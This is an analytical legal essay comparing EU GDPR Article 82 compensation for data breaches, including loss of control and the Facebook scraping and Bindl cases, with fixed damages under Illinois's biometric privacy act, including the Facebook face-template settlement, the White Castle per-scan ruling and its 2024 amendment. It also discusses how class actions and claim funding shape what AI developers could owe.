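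National legislators have limited power to exempt companies from Article 82 claims. Legal Newsdesk Sweden charges for access to a database of criminal judgments, and a man with a conviction sued it for damages because it did not erase his data promptly when he asked. Swedish law treated the database as protected expression, outside the GDPR. The CJEU's *Monthly Case Law Digest July 2026* (2026) reports that countries may make such exemptions only for journalism and for academic, artistic or literary expression. Selling unedited court documents does not appear to qualify as journalism, although the Swedish court must check the facts. The ruling revived a claim for SEK 300,000, according to PPC Land's *CJEU blocks Sweden's GDPR exemption, reviving SEK 300,000 damages claim*. The ruling could matter to developers that collect public records, since the documents in this case were already public.

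### Fear, annoyance and embarrassment

Most people whose data is leaked never lose money because of it, or cannot show that they did, so their claims depend on emotional harm. In the Bulgarian tax case, the Court of Justice accepted that fear of misuse can itself be non-material damage, even if nobody has misused the data yet. But a national court must check that the fear is well founded.

In *MediaMarktSaturn* (C-687/21), decided in January 2024, the Court held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse does not justify compensation. An employee at a German electronics shop had mistakenly given one customer's purchase and contract documents to another, and the shop recovered them within about half an hour. The risk is purely hypothetical if, for example, no third party ever learned what the documents contained.

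The feelings in *Quirin Privatbank* were less closely tied to any danger. A man applied for a job at a German bank through a professional networking site. A bank employee meant to tell him that the bank could not meet his salary expectations, but sent the message to someone else. The recipient, who had once worked with the applicant, forwarded the message to him and asked whether he was looking for a job. The applicant said he feared that the recipient would pass the information to employers in their industry, and felt humiliated that a possible competitor knew his salary negotiations had failed.

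A court in Darmstadt awarded the claimant €1,000. The appeal court in Frankfurt overturned the award because it considered that even proven humiliation would not be damage. Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, then asked the CJEU whether annoyance, worry and similar feelings can count as damage when they are part of the ordinary risks of life. The CJEU answered that they can, provided the claimant shows that he has these feelings, with their negative consequences, because of the infringement.

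This helps someone who sues alone and can describe to a judge what happened. It helps much less when millions of people claim together, because a leak will have frightened some of them, mildly irritated others and gone unnoticed by many. But if loss of control over personal data is damage in its own right, everyone in a leaked file has suffered at least that much, and a court can value it once for all of them.

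### Is loss of control damage or only a cause of it?

A person loses control of their personal data when they no longer decide who holds or uses it. The preamble to the GDPR lists this as an example of the damage a data breach can cause, along with identity theft and financial loss. In *Österreichische Post*, the Court of Justice did not need to decide whether loss of control is enough to count as damage, and its later wording has been hard to interpret.

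On one reading of Article 82, losing control of personal data is itself damage. A claimant who shows that strangers obtained her phone number because a company broke the GDPR has proved her case, and the court only has to decide the amount of compensation. On the other reading, she must also prove that the loss of control caused damage, such as anxiety or many fraudulent calls. This requirement would make most mass claims far harder to win.

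The German Federal Court faced this choice in a case against Facebook. Unknown people had entered large numbers of made-up phone numbers into a Facebook tool for finding friends. Whenever a number matched an account, they copied, or "scraped", the public information from that person's profile. In April 2021 the data of about 533 million users appeared online, including those of about six million Germans. One of them sued because the published data linked his phone number to his name, workplace and gender. The first court awarded him €250, but the appeal court awarded him nothing.

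On November 18, 2024, the Federal Court held that even a brief loss of control over personal data can be damage. The claimant did not have to show that anyone had misused his data or that he had suffered further noticeable harm. The judges sent the case back for a new decision and indicated that they would not object to about €100 for loss of control alone. A claimant who proved distress beyond the ordinary inconvenience might receive more. The figure quickly became a reference point because the court had chosen the case for its new lead decision procedure, which is meant to guide lower courts through thousands of similar claims.

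Critics replied that the Federal Court had misread the Court of Justice. In *Gemeinde Ummendorf* (C-456/22), a German municipality put documents containing personal data on its website for three days. The law firm DAC Beachcroft quotes the Court as saying that nothing prevented such a short loss of control from "causing" non-material damage, but that the people concerned "must also demonstrate" that they had suffered it. If loss of control were itself the damage, this requirement would seem to add nothing.

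The Federal Court answered its critics in November 2025, in a case about a music streaming service. A contractor had failed to delete all its copies of users' data, and someone stole some of the copies and offered them for sale. *GDPR damages for loss of control in the EU* (Allnutt and Becker, 2026) reports that the judges conceded that the wording of the European rulings was inconsistent, especially between languages. The English and French versions often describe loss of control as "causing" damage, while some German versions describe a person as "suffering" damage as a result of it.

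But the judges thought the critics' reading left nothing that could count as damage. The Court of Justice has repeatedly held that a claimant need not prove additional tangible consequences. If loss of control is only the cause of the damage, the damage must be something that follows it but falls short of a tangible consequence, and it is hard to say what that could be. The judges also noted that the Court had described loss of control in several rulings as capable of constituting damage, and that the GDPR's preamble lists it as a type of damage.

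This seems the better argument. It still requires proof, since a claimant must show that her data were among those that leaked and that she had control over them before the leak. But the streaming case was a weak test of the argument, because the thieves had already put the data up for sale and the claimant said he was worried about it, so he could have succeeded on either reading.

A German regional court in Erfurt had asked the CJEU directly whether a mere, short-term loss of control is non-material damage, but the referral ended without an answer in February 2026. A month later, in *Brillen Rottler*, the CJEU held that non-material damage includes loss of control over one's data, and even uncertainty about whether a company has processed them, if the claimant shows that she actually suffered it. Allnutt and Becker, who work at a firm that defends companies, read this as confirming the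 German position but describe the European position as still open to debate. The ruling moves toward the German position, but the Court again required proof of actual damage without explaining what would suffice.

Two of the remaining uncertainties matter for AI. Allnutt and Becker think a claimant probably has to show that a third party gained access to the data, which would be easy after a leak but harder if a developer only kept data it should not have collected. They also ask whether people can lose control of data they had already made public. This matters for AI developers because they collect photographs from open websites and posts from public forums in bulk. The Federal Court has been fairly strict with companies on a related point. It held that an earlier hack of the same data does not rule out damage from a later one, because each theft increases the risk of misuse, but that the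 earlier hack may reduce the compensation.

The Court of Justice has another chance to clarify the matter in *Bindl v Commission*. Thomas Bindl used a "Sign in with Facebook" link to register for an event through a European Commission website. This sent his IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, to Meta in the United States without the safeguards that EU law required. In January 2025 the General Court, the EU's lower court, awarded him the €400 he had claimed for the transfer. According to SCL's *General Court orders Commission to pay damages to website visitor*, the damage was his uncertainty about what was happening to his data. The case fell under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation's rules on this point closely resemble the GDPR's.

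Both sides appealed (Tar, *Misapplied GDPR rules are focus of EU Commission’s appeal to top court*, 2025). Bindl wants another €800 and argues that his loss of control is damage he can claim for (Official Journal of the European Union, *Appeal brought by Mr Thomas Bindl*, 2025). The Commission contends that the General Court misapplied the requirement of non-material damage. In October 2025 the Court of Justice allowed Meta to support the Commission, because the outcome could affect the company's own data transfers (LexisNexis, *CJEU admits Meta to EU–US data transfer appeals*, 2025). An award of €400 means little to the Commission, but Meta could face claims from the great many people who have used the same kind of link. The Court does not appear to have ruled yet.

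### Claimants who create their own damage

If refusing an access request can lead to compensation, and uncertainty about one's data counts as damage, people can try to make money by provoking refusals. Lawyers call this "GDPR hopping", as Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU First Request for Access May Be Rejected as Abusive Under GDPR* explains. Someone signs up for a newsletter, soon asks the company for all the data it holds on them, and claims damages if the answer is late, incomplete or negative.

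An Austrian resident subscribed to the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a family-run optician in western Germany, and asked for access to his data thirteen days later. The company refused, and he repeated the request and added a claim for damages. The company then asked a local court to declare that it owed him nothing, citing public reports that he made such requests systematically.

The Court of Justice gave companies two defenses. They may refuse even a first request as excessive if they can show that the person made it only to create the conditions for a claim. A history of many requests followed by many claims can count as evidence of this. The company also owes nothing if the claimant handed over his data for that purpose, because his own decision then caused the loss of control or the uncertainty and broke the causal link.

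The CJEU stressed that companies may refuse on this ground only exceptionally and must prove the abusive intention themselves. The ruling should therefore do little to hinder ordinary mass claims. Someone who joined Facebook to keep in touch with friends, and signed up with a claims company years later after seeing an advertisement about the leak, did not create the damage. They may be suing for money, but the harm occurred before they decided to sue. Cases will be harder when people have both a real interest in their data and a financial one, such as an activist who asks twenty AI developers whether they trained on her writing and sues the ones that do not reply.

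In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would give companies wider grounds for refusing access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. As proposed, the package would leave Article 82 unchanged.

### What one claim is worth

The GDPR contains no scale of damages, and the Court's rulings on the amount mostly concern what national courts must ignore. National courts may not use the Article 83 criteria for fines, which include whether the company acted deliberately and how much it gained. Nor may they consider how serious the company's fault was, as the Court held in C-667/21 and the *juris* case and repeated in *Quirin Privatbank*. This rule departs from German practice, since German courts traditionally award more for non-material harm when the wrongdoer behaved badly.

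A developer that copies a million private profiles because of a programming error owes the same compensation under Article 82 as one that does so deliberately, knowing it to be illegal, if the people concerned suffer the same distress. Under the Illinois biometric law, the second developer could owe five times as much as the first. A European claimant might argue that deliberate misuse upset her more, but her claim would then be for the additional distress, which she would have to prove.

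Compensation can be very small. In the CJEU's *Scalable Capital* (2024), unknown people had obtained data on customers of a trading app, including copies of identity cards, but had apparently not used the data for fraud. The Court accepted that a court may award a small amount, which the law firm Heuking (2024) describes as symbolic, if it fully compensates for the damage. The Court also held that the data theft was not identity theft, because nobody had yet assumed a customer's identity, but that compensation does not require identity theft. In another case, a Latvian consumer agency had imitated a journalist in a video without his consent. The Court held that an apology can be sufficient if national law allows it and it fully compensates for the damage.

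German courts had been able to reduce damages when the claimant also obtained an injunction against repetition. The CJEU ruled this out in *Quirin Privatbank* because an injunction prevents future harm but does not compensate for past harm. In the same judgment, it held that the GDPR itself gives people no right to a purely preventive injunction if they do not ask for erasure, though each country may provide one. Whether a private suit can directly force a company to stop therefore depends partly on national law. In *Österreichische Post*, the Vienna court granted the claimant such an injunction but refused him damages.

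The sums that courts have considered show how little they have in common.

| What happened | Sum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Österreichische Post inferred a man's party preference and kept it to itself | €1,000 claimed | Refused by two Austrian courts; the Court of Justice then rejected the rule on which the appeal court relied |
| Quirin Privatbank sent an applicant's salary negotiations to an acquaintance | €1,000 awarded | Overturned on appeal; the Court of Justice then rejected the view that humiliation cannot be damage |
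| Strangers linked Facebook users' phone numbers to their profiles and published them | About €100 | Indicated by the German Federal Court for loss of control alone |
| A Commission website sent a visitor's IP address to Meta | €400 awarded | Both sides appealed |
| Natixis gathered evidence against an employee unlawfully | €5,000 awarded | Overturned because the court had presumed the damage |

It is hard to see why a visitor whose IP address reached one American company should receive four times as much as someone whose name, workplace and phone number are on the open internet. The General Court awarded what Bindl asked for. The German judges presented €100 as the value of the harm, but they may have been influenced by knowing that their figure would apply to thousands of pending cases and potentially to millions of people. A developer estimating its liability must therefore guess both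 the number of people and the sum per person, and either guess could be far off.

### Deterrence when few people claim

If all six million Germans affected by the Facebook leak claimed €100 each, damages would total €600 million. If only 10,000 did, the total would be €1 million, even though the leak caused the same harm.

Suppose Facebook could have prevented the scraping by spending €5 million on better limits for its search tool. By the German court's valuation, this would have avoided €600 million of harm in one country. But if Facebook had expected 10,000 claims, it would have saved only €1 million in damages, so Article 82 would have given it no financial reason to spend the money. To break even, it would have needed to expect 50,000 claims, which is fewer than one for every hundred people affected.

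The losing side in a German civil case generally pays both sides' legal costs, so an award of €100 can cost the company a good deal more than that. But if a claimant asks for €1,000 and receives €100, the court may make her pay most of the costs. Few people would take that risk for €100, so it matters a great deal whether they can combine their claims.

Economists recommend multiplying damages when injurers often escape payment. Here the multiplier would have to be 600, which would give each of the 10,000 claimants €60,000. Article 82 forbids this because none of them suffered nearly that much harm. A court also cannot increase damages for deliberate wrongdoing or for the profit the company made, which are the usual ways of making up for a low rate of claims.

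There is a reasonable case for this restraint. The Austrian Supreme Court argued in *Österreichische Post* that the GDPR already provides for severe penalties, so courts need not award high damages to make it effective. In November 2022 the Irish data protection authority fined Meta €265 million over the scraping of Facebook data. About 2.65 million people, or 44 percent of the Germans affected, would have to recover €100 each to match that fine. If regulators reliably impose such fines, punitive damages would punish a company twice. In theory, purely compensatory damages would also give a company the right incentive if everyone claimed and €100 accurately measured the harm, though that amount is too high if most people would hardly have noticed the loss.

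The weak point of Article 82 is that it does not increase damages when a regulator does not act, or require payment to people who never claim. A purely compensatory rule can deter well only if claiming is easy enough that a large share of victims do it, or if someone pays them without being asked.

After hackers stole the data of 1.2 million people from Latvia's Road Traffic Safety Directorate, Ineta Ziemele, a judge of the Court of Justice, said on Latvian television that all of them were entitled to compensation for moral harm and need not wait for anyone to misuse the data. According to Daily Baltic's *EU judge says CSDD data breach victims deserve compensation* (2026), Ziemele thought that the responsible institutions, not individual residents, should decide how to provide it. At the German figure of €100 each, compensation would come to €120 million. Her remarks are not a ruling, and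 the case law still requires each claimant to prove damage. But if loss of control over data counts as damage, showing that a claimant's data was in the stolen file comes close to proving it.

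## Fixed damages under the Illinois biometric law and the Facebook case

Unlike Article 82, BIPA does not require claimants to prove damage. It sets fixed damages for each violation, and a claimant only has to show that the company broke one of the act's rules negligently, recklessly or intentionally.

### The rules and the prices

A company that holds fingerprints, voiceprints or face scans must publish a written policy on how long it keeps them. It must destroy the data once it has served its purpose, or within three years of the company's last contact with the person if that comes sooner. Before collecting anything, the company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long. It must also get the person's informed written consent (a "written release"), which an employer may make a condition of the job. The law also bars companies from selling or profiting from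 the data, limits who else may receive it, and requires reasonable security.

In the act's opening findings, the Illinois General Assembly justified these rules by pointing out that people can replace a stolen social security number but not a fingerprint. It also admitted that nobody fully knew where the technology would lead. Legislators passed the act unanimously in 2008, according to the ACLU of Illinois' *Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA)*. The act exempts government bodies and their contractors, banks covered by federal financial privacy law, and health care patients' data. The rules therefore mostly affect employers and consumer technology companies. They also cover voiceprints, so people have used them to sue AI developers over recordings of speech.

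A company owes $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, plus legal fees, and the court can also issue an injunction. A company that broke the rules despite taking reasonable care owes no fixed damages, so the act does not impose strict liability. In practice, a company that never asked for consent will struggle to show that it took reasonable care, unless it had good reason to think the act did not apply to its product.

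### Suing without any further injury

The act gives the right to sue to any person "aggrieved" by a violation, and companies argued for years that this meant someone the violation had actually harmed. The test case involved the amusement park company Six Flags, which scanned the thumb of a boy with a season pass so that he could get through the gate faster. His mother sued because the park had given no written notice and obtained no consent, but she did not allege that he had been harmed. An Illinois appeals court held in 2017 that a technical violation alone was not enough. In January 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court disagreed in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags*, which Proskauer's *Finding Article III Standing, Ninth Circuit Declines to Do an About Face* (2019) calls a blockbuster ruling.

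The Illinois judges reasoned that a company invades a person's rights under the act whenever it ignores the rules on that person's data. They thought the legislature's strategy was to impose safeguards that apply before anyone's data is compromised and to expose companies that ignore them to "substantial potential liability". The damages were thus meant partly to deter violations from the start, whereas the EU's Court of Justice has denied that Article 82 has any deterrent function.

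The US Constitution also limits federal courts to cases in which the claimant has suffered a concrete injury, a requirement known as standing. In 2016 the US Supreme Court held in *Spokeo v. Robins* that breaking a rule about data doesn't always injure anyone, and gave the example of publishing a wrong zip code. Facebook, which users had sued over its face recognition software, relied on this ruling to argue that the users needed to show some real-world harm, such as a lost job or at least anxiety.

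The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the argument in August 2019. In *Patel v. Facebook, Inc*, Judge Ikuta (2019) asked whether the Illinois rules protect a concrete interest or only a formality, and whether the alleged violation harmed that interest. People had been able to sue over invasions of privacy for more than a century. Once Facebook had a template of someone's face, it could pick that person out of the hundreds of millions of photos uploaded each day. Ikuta thought it likely that the template could also identify a person in a surveillance photo, and possible that it could be used to unlock a phone. Making the template without consent was therefore the harm the act was meant to prevent. This is close to the German Federal Court's view that loss of control over data is damage in itself.

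Courts had found no concrete injury in two other cases, where the claimants plainly knew about the scan. In one, the claimant had rented a locker that opened with a fingerprint. In the other, the claimants had bought a basketball video game that put their own faces on the players. They had clicked through a notice and then stood in front of a camera for about 15 minutes. Crowell & Moring's *Ninth Circuit Rejects Facebook's Article III Argument; Biometric Lawsuit Will Proceed* (2019) concluded that the Facebook ruling had split the federal appeals courts and might prompt Supreme Court review. But on January 21, 2020, the Supreme Court declined to hear Facebook's appeal, according to its docket for *Facebook, Inc., Petitioner v. Nimesh Patel, et al* (2019).

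Standing probably mattered less than the years of argument over it suggest. The requirement applies only in federal courts, and Facebook had moved one of the suits there from an Illinois state court. If it had won on standing, that suit would probably have gone back to state court, where *Rosenbach* had settled the question in the users' favor.

### Tag Suggestions in court

Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature proposed the names of friends who appeared in a photo. The software looked for faces in each uploaded photo, adjusted any it found to a standard size and angle, and computed a "face signature" for each, a string of numbers representing that image of the face. It then compared the signature with stored templates. A template was also a string of numbers, calculated from a user's earlier photos, that marked the boundary between that user's signatures and everyone else's. If a new signature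 fell inside the boundary, the software suggested that user's name. Facebook kept the templates but not the signatures.

Three Illinois users sued in 2015, and Judge James Donato in San Francisco heard their cases together. The users alleged that Facebook had never told them in writing about the templates, had obtained no release and had published no schedule for deleting the templates. Facebook argued that its user agreement made California law apply, which would have ended the case because the claim existed only under Illinois law. Donato heard evidence and decided that Illinois law applied.

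The way the software worked then limited who could be in the class. The users' lawyers wanted to include everyone in Illinois whose face appeared in an uploaded photo. But the software failed to find or align about 24 percent of faces, so it never computed signatures for them, and Facebook could not reliably tell afterwards which photos it had processed. In April 2018 Donato refused that class and certified a narrower one: Facebook users in Illinois for whom the company had created and stored a template after June 7, 2011. The court could use the templates to identify these people. A company that processes people's data without recording whose it was may therefore be harder to sue in a class action, even if it has treated them no better.

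Facebook also argued that because its servers were outside Illinois, each user would need a separate hearing about where the violation took place. Ikuta answered that a court could settle this once for the whole class. Facebook further objected that damages in the billions made a class action unsuitable. The appeals court found nothing in the act to suggest that Illinois legislators had wanted a cap, and refused to create one by denying certification. Donato had reasoned that even for $1,000 or $5,000, no individual would find it worthwhile to pay for an examination of Facebook's code against a company so willing to fight.

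### A rejected offer and a $650 million settlement

Eight days after the Supreme Court declined to hear Facebook's appeal, the users' lawyers announced that the company would pay $550 million, as Stoller (2020) reported in *Facebook to pay $550 million in one of largest privacy settlements*. Donato refused to approve the deal. At a June 2020 hearing covered by Courthouse News, a lawyer for the class put the maximum recovery at $47 billion, or $5,000 for each of about 9.4 million people. Donato called the offer a discount of almost 99 percent from what the legislature had intended and said this was "meant to be an expensive violation".

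Donato also asked why the lawyers had given up on the higher rate of $5,000. In 2019 Facebook had agreed to pay the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) $5 billion over claims that it had broken an earlier order by deceiving users about their privacy. Donato suggested the same conduct could show that the company had violated the Illinois act recklessly or intentionally. The regulator's case might therefore have made the private claims worth five times as much. The class's lawyer disagreed, because the evidence suggested Facebook had sincerely believed the act did not cover uploaded photographs. Facebook had even urged Australia to adopt the Illinois definition of biometric information.

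The two sides returned with better terms, including another $100 million from Facebook. The company agreed to switch off face recognition for every user who had not opted in, and one of its product managers testified that the new default would apply worldwide. Facebook also agreed to delete class members' templates unless they gave express consent after a separate explanation, and to delete the templates of members who had been inactive for three years. The class kept its right to sue Instagram, WhatsApp and Oculus, which the first deal would have released from similar claims even though those services had not used the feature.

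Donato gave the settlement final approval in February 2021 (*In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2021). Nobody knew exactly how many people were in the class. The notice list had about 9.4 million people, but Facebook's data supported an estimate of 6.9 million members, which the table uses.

| | Total | Per class member |
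|---|---|---|
| Every violation reckless or intentional | $34.5 billion | $5,000 |
| Every violation negligent | $6.9 billion | $1,000 |
| Rejected offer | $550 million | $80 |
| Final settlement | $650 million | $94 |

The extra $100 million raised the payment from 1.2 to 1.4 percent of the $47 billion maximum, which hardly changed the discount that had troubled Donato. Two objectors complained about it much as Donato had in June. They assumed at least a 15 percent chance of winning at trial and valued the case at about $1.88 billion. Donato replied that they had no basis for the 15 percent figure, and that few lawyers would go to trial with an 85 percent chance of losing.

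Donato had better reasons than that retort for approving the settlement. At trial, a jury might have found that the software analyzed photographs, which the act excludes, rather than the geometry of faces. Facebook's lawyer said the software relied more on features such as lighting. The jury might also have decided that users had consented, or that Facebook had made an honest mistake about the law. The plaintiffs' standing was also still in doubt, because the Supreme Court was about to hear a related case. The Court tightened the standing requirement in June 2021, four months after the approval.

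Even a complete victory might not have brought the class billions. Several courts have suggested that fixed damages for a very large class can violate the constitutional guarantee of due process if the total is out of all proportion to the harm. Donato had earlier noted that a judge could reduce such an award, and the lawyer for the class thought a reduction almost certain. If everyone expected a reduction, the statutory amount was mainly a starting point for negotiation. The $650 million settlement is roughly the expected loss from a 9 percent chance of owing $6.9 billion, but also from a 65 percent chance of owing $1 billion, so the amount doesn't show which Facebook had in mind.

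Class members who filed claims received at least $345 each, more than the $150 that WGCU (2020) had reported as the expected payment under the first deal. About 1.57 million people filed, roughly 22 percent of the class, compared with the 4 to 9 percent typical of consumer cases. Facebook had notified users through its own app as well as by email. At Donato's suggestion, the lawyers also consulted a behavioral economist, who advised them that people tend to do nothing when they can. Anyone who tried to leave the claims website without filing then had to click a button acknowledging that their share would go to others.

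The high claim rate did not change what Facebook paid, because unclaimed money went to the people who had filed claims rather than back to the company. If every class member had filed, each would have received about $80. The lawyers asked for $110 million, which Donato calculated as $3,654 per hour worked. He awarded them $97.5 million, or 15 percent of the fund.

### The end of face recognition on Facebook

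On November 2, 2021, eight months after the approval, Facebook announced that it would shut the system down and delete more than a billion face templates. In *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*, Jerome Pesenti (2021), then the company's vice president for AI, cited "growing societal concerns" and the lack of clear rules from regulators. He did not mention the Illinois lawsuit.

The settlement had not required a shutdown. It allowed Facebook to keep scanning anyone who agreed, and more than a third of its daily users had opted in. A company with valid consent faces little legal risk under BIPA, so the threat of further damages in Illinois is a weak explanation for why Facebook gave the system up everywhere. The threat better explains why Facebook had earlier started asking for consent. Asking is easy, but it has a real drawback for the company if, as here, up to two-thirds of users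 don't agree.

It is also hard to tell whether the lawsuit or the FTC led Facebook to ask users for consent. According to DW's *Facebook to end its facial recognition system*, the company had already cut back its tagging suggestions in 2019, following the Illinois suit. But EFF, a digital rights group, traced that year's new consent procedure to the FTC settlement, which required Facebook to obtain consent from people who still had Tag Suggestions. Facebook's announcement of the change did not mention this requirement. Donato asked whether the first deal in the Illinois suit gave users anything the FTC had not already obtained. He was satisfied with the revised terms, so the lawsuit probably added something, perhaps the default setting or the deletion of old templates in Illinois. These documents do not show how much Facebook would have done anyway.

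Facebook also faced other pressures by 2021. The privacy group EPIC (2021) had complained to the FTC about the system in 2011 and again in 2018. San Francisco had banned its police from using face recognition. S&P Global (2021) reported that Facebook was under intense scrutiny in the United States and Europe over leaked internal documents when it made the announcement. Texas, which later obtained $1.4 billion from the company, did not sue until 2022. The timing suggests at most that the Illinois suit was one of several reasons for the decision, and the suit may have contributed partly by adding to the public concern that Pesenti cited.

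After the shutdown, Facebook's software for blind people could no longer name the friends in a photo, only report how many people were there. *Facebook, But Not Meta, Ends Face Recognition* (Tsai, 2021) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford, who pointed out that the company was deleting the face templates but keeping DeepFace, its face recognition model. A damages claim for collecting templates gives people no obvious way to make a company give up a model it has already built.

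Pesenti had said that the company, which had just renamed itself Meta, would keep working on face recognition for narrower purposes, such as helping people back into locked accounts. In October 2024 Meta began testing it for account recovery and for spotting fake advertisements, according to Axios' *Meta's new facial recognition helps recover accounts, spot fake ads* (2024). The company told Axios that it had first consulted regulators and privacy experts. Meta had therefore abandoned one use of face recognition while pursuing others. This is roughly the result one would hope for from a law about consent, although the law may not have caused it.

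### Damages for every scan

The calculations in the Facebook case counted each person once. But the act allows damages "for each violation", and many employers have workers scan a finger at every shift. Latrina Cothron, a manager at the hamburger chain White Castle, sued the company over such scans. In February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held in *Cothron v. White Castle* that a company violates the act "with every scan or transmission", in the words of McGuireWoods' *Seventh Circuit Delivers Major Win for Businesses* (2026).

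White Castle estimated that this could cost it more than $17 billion, according to DLA Piper's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA's 2024 Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). The company had told the court that the class might include 9,500 current and former employees. At $1,000 per scan, $17 billion works out to about 1,800 scans per person, or about four years of scanning twice a shift. White Castle and its supporters warned of "annihilative liability", as ArentFox Schiff's *Damages-Limiting Amendment to BIPA Applies Retroactively* (2026) recounts. The judges thought the act's wording left them no choice, but they invited the legislature to reconsider it.

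Counting scans makes little sense as a deterrent. A worker whose employer takes her fingerprint without permission loses control of it on the first day, and the thousandth scan adds little to the harm. The larger sum would not make most employers more careful either, because few could pay even a small part of it. The rule did give claimants a strong position in settlement talks, whatever the merits of the case.

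The legislature responded with the amendment of August 2, 2024, which limits each person to one recovery for repeated collection by the same method. A separate clause applies the same limit to repeated disclosure of the data to the same recipient. The amendment also makes clear that an electronic signature counts as a written release, so a company can obtain consent with a click.

For White Castle's 9,500 workers, the two rules give these totals:

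| | Negligent ($1,000) | Reckless or intentional ($5,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 1,800 scans per worker counts | $17.1 billion | $85.5 billion |
| One recovery per worker | $9.5 million | $47.5 million |
| One for collecting the data and one for disclosing it | $19 million | $95 million |

The last row assumes that each worker can receive one payment for collection and another for disclosure, because the text states the limit separately for each. A court might instead allow each worker only one payment overall. Under any reading, the amendment cut the exposure by more than 99%.

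Legislators did not specify whether the change applied to lawsuits already filed. State and federal trial judges disagreed, according to Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit holds BIPA damages amendment applies retroactively*. On April 1, 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, decided three such cases together as *Clay v. Union Pacific*. All three judges held that the new limit covers pending suits. Under Illinois law, a change to remedies normally applies to existing cases, while a change to people's duties does not. The court found that the amendment changed only the damages available, not the standards of liability, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Gregg v. Central Transport, LLC* (2026), a summary of one of the three cases.

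*Clay* does not bind the Illinois state courts, and the state's supreme court has the final word on what an Illinois law means. The ruling may also send more cases to state court, so some employers who benefit from it could end up before judges who are free to disagree with it. Federal courts can generally hear this kind of class action only if more than $5 million is at stake. If each worker can recover $5,000 only once, a class of 1,000 or fewer can't exceed that amount. Jackson Lewis' *BIPA Cases* (2026) therefore says that federal courts may have to reconsider whether they have jurisdiction.

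The amendment removes most of the potential liability of an employer with a fingerprint clock, but it does much less for a company whose product scans millions of people. Facebook's $34.5 billion figure was already based on one payment per person, and the $32.5 billion claim against Apple would be too if it covers 6.5 million users at $5,000 each. An AI developer that collects many people's faces or voices once each therefore faces almost the same potential liability as before.

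### A price fixed in advance

A developer can calculate its maximum exposure in Illinois by multiplying the number of people by $1,000 or $5,000. Under Article 82, it would have to guess both the number of successful claims and the value of each. Fault is easier to establish in Europe, though, because courts there presume it, whereas a claimant in Illinois must show at least negligence.

Illinois judges may award less than the full statutory amount, and Vedder's *BIPA Bellwether* (2026), a commentary from another law firm, predicts that *Clay* will strengthen defendants' argument that damages are discretionary. When judges award the full amount, a company owes the same $1,000 for suggesting a friend's name under a holiday photo as for helping a stranger identify someone in the street. A European court could award more for the street identification, at least if the person identified was more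 distressed and could prove it.

Facebook has faced mass claims in both Illinois and Germany. The harms differed, but the sums per person were similar. Facebook paid about $94 per class member in Illinois, and the German Federal Court suggested about €100 for each user whose phone number had leaked. Paying every affected user in Germany would have cost €600 million, which is also close to the Illinois total. But Facebook owes nothing to people in Germany who never claim, whereas in Illinois it paid for all 6.9 million class members, including the three-quarters who did not file. This difference comes from the class action rather than the fixed damages, although fixed damages made the class much easier to certify.

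## How small claims are combined into large ones

Facebook's Illinois settlement covered 6.9 million people because US procedure allowed three users to sue for the rest. Hardly any of the others would have sued alone. The US appeals judge Richard Posner wrote in 2004 that without a class action, 17 million people would realistically bring no suits, because "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30". A European with a claim for €100 has similarly little reason to sue alone, so how much Article 82 can cost a developer depends largely on the rules for combining claims.

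Someone has to pay for a combined case long before it brings in any money. Suppose a funder does so in return for a share of what each person receives. It makes a profit only if

n × (s × v − k) > F

Here n is the number of people in the case, v the average award, s the funder's share, k the cost of proving one person's harm, and F the fixed cost of lawyers, experts and investigation. If the award is €100, the share 10 percent and the fixed cost €3 million, the funder needs 300,000 people to break even, even if the case is certain to win and nobody has to prove individual harm. If proving each person's harm costs €5, the funder needs 600,000. At €10 or more, the funder loses money however many people join. Much of the law on collective claims determines either who is included, which affects n, or what each person must prove, which affects k.

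### The US class action step by step

A class action starts with a few named plaintiffs, whose lawyers usually pay the costs in return for a share of any recovery. The losing side normally pays only its own legal fees, so class members risk almost nothing.

The judge then decides whether to certify the class. Under Rule 23 of the federal procedural rules, the group must be too large for everyone to join an ordinary suit, and its members must share at least one question of law or fact. The named plaintiffs must have claims typical of the class and be able to represent the other members fairly. When the class wants damages, the common questions must also outweigh the individual ones, and a class action must be better than the alternatives. Facebook's users met these tests because the company had treated them all alike, and because fixed damages meant the court did not have to ask how each user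 felt about that treatment.

After a judge certifies the class, its members receive notice and a deadline for opting out. Most cases then settle. The judge reviews the terms, lets members object and holds a final hearing. The first Facebook offer failed at this stage, and the Clearview settlement was approved but later overturned on appeal. The judge also sets the lawyers' fee, often at about a quarter of the settlement fund.

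### Arbitration clauses and the standing requirement

Many US consumer contracts require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator, one at a time, and to give up class actions. California's courts used to refuse to enforce class-action waivers when the sums were small. The US Supreme Court overrode that rule in 2011 in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion*, a case about $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. OpenAI's 2024 terms for US consumers contained an arbitration clause and a class-action waiver. Facebook's terms sent disputes to a California court instead, so its users could sue as a class.

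These clauses bind only people who agreed to them. A developer can therefore protect itself against its own customers much more easily than against strangers whose photographs or writing it has copied.

Lawyers can also make arbitration expensive for companies by filing thousands of individual demands at once, because the company usually pays most of the arbitrator's fees. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with 5,010 couriers, at a cost of about $9.5 million. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021 after receiving about 75,000 demands, many of them over recordings by its voice assistant Alexa. Other companies have rewritten their clauses so that arbitrators handle such demands in batches, which removes much of this financial pressure.

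The standing requirement limits class actions even where no contract does. The credit reporting company TransUnion sold a service that flagged people whose names matched a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The service compared only first and last names, so it flagged many people wrongly. A jury awarded 8,185 of them about $60 million, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million. In June 2021 the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* that only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to other businesses could recover damages for the false flags. The other 6,332 had the same flag in their files, but nobody outside the company had seen it. The five-justice majority compared these unsent flags to a defamatory letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer.

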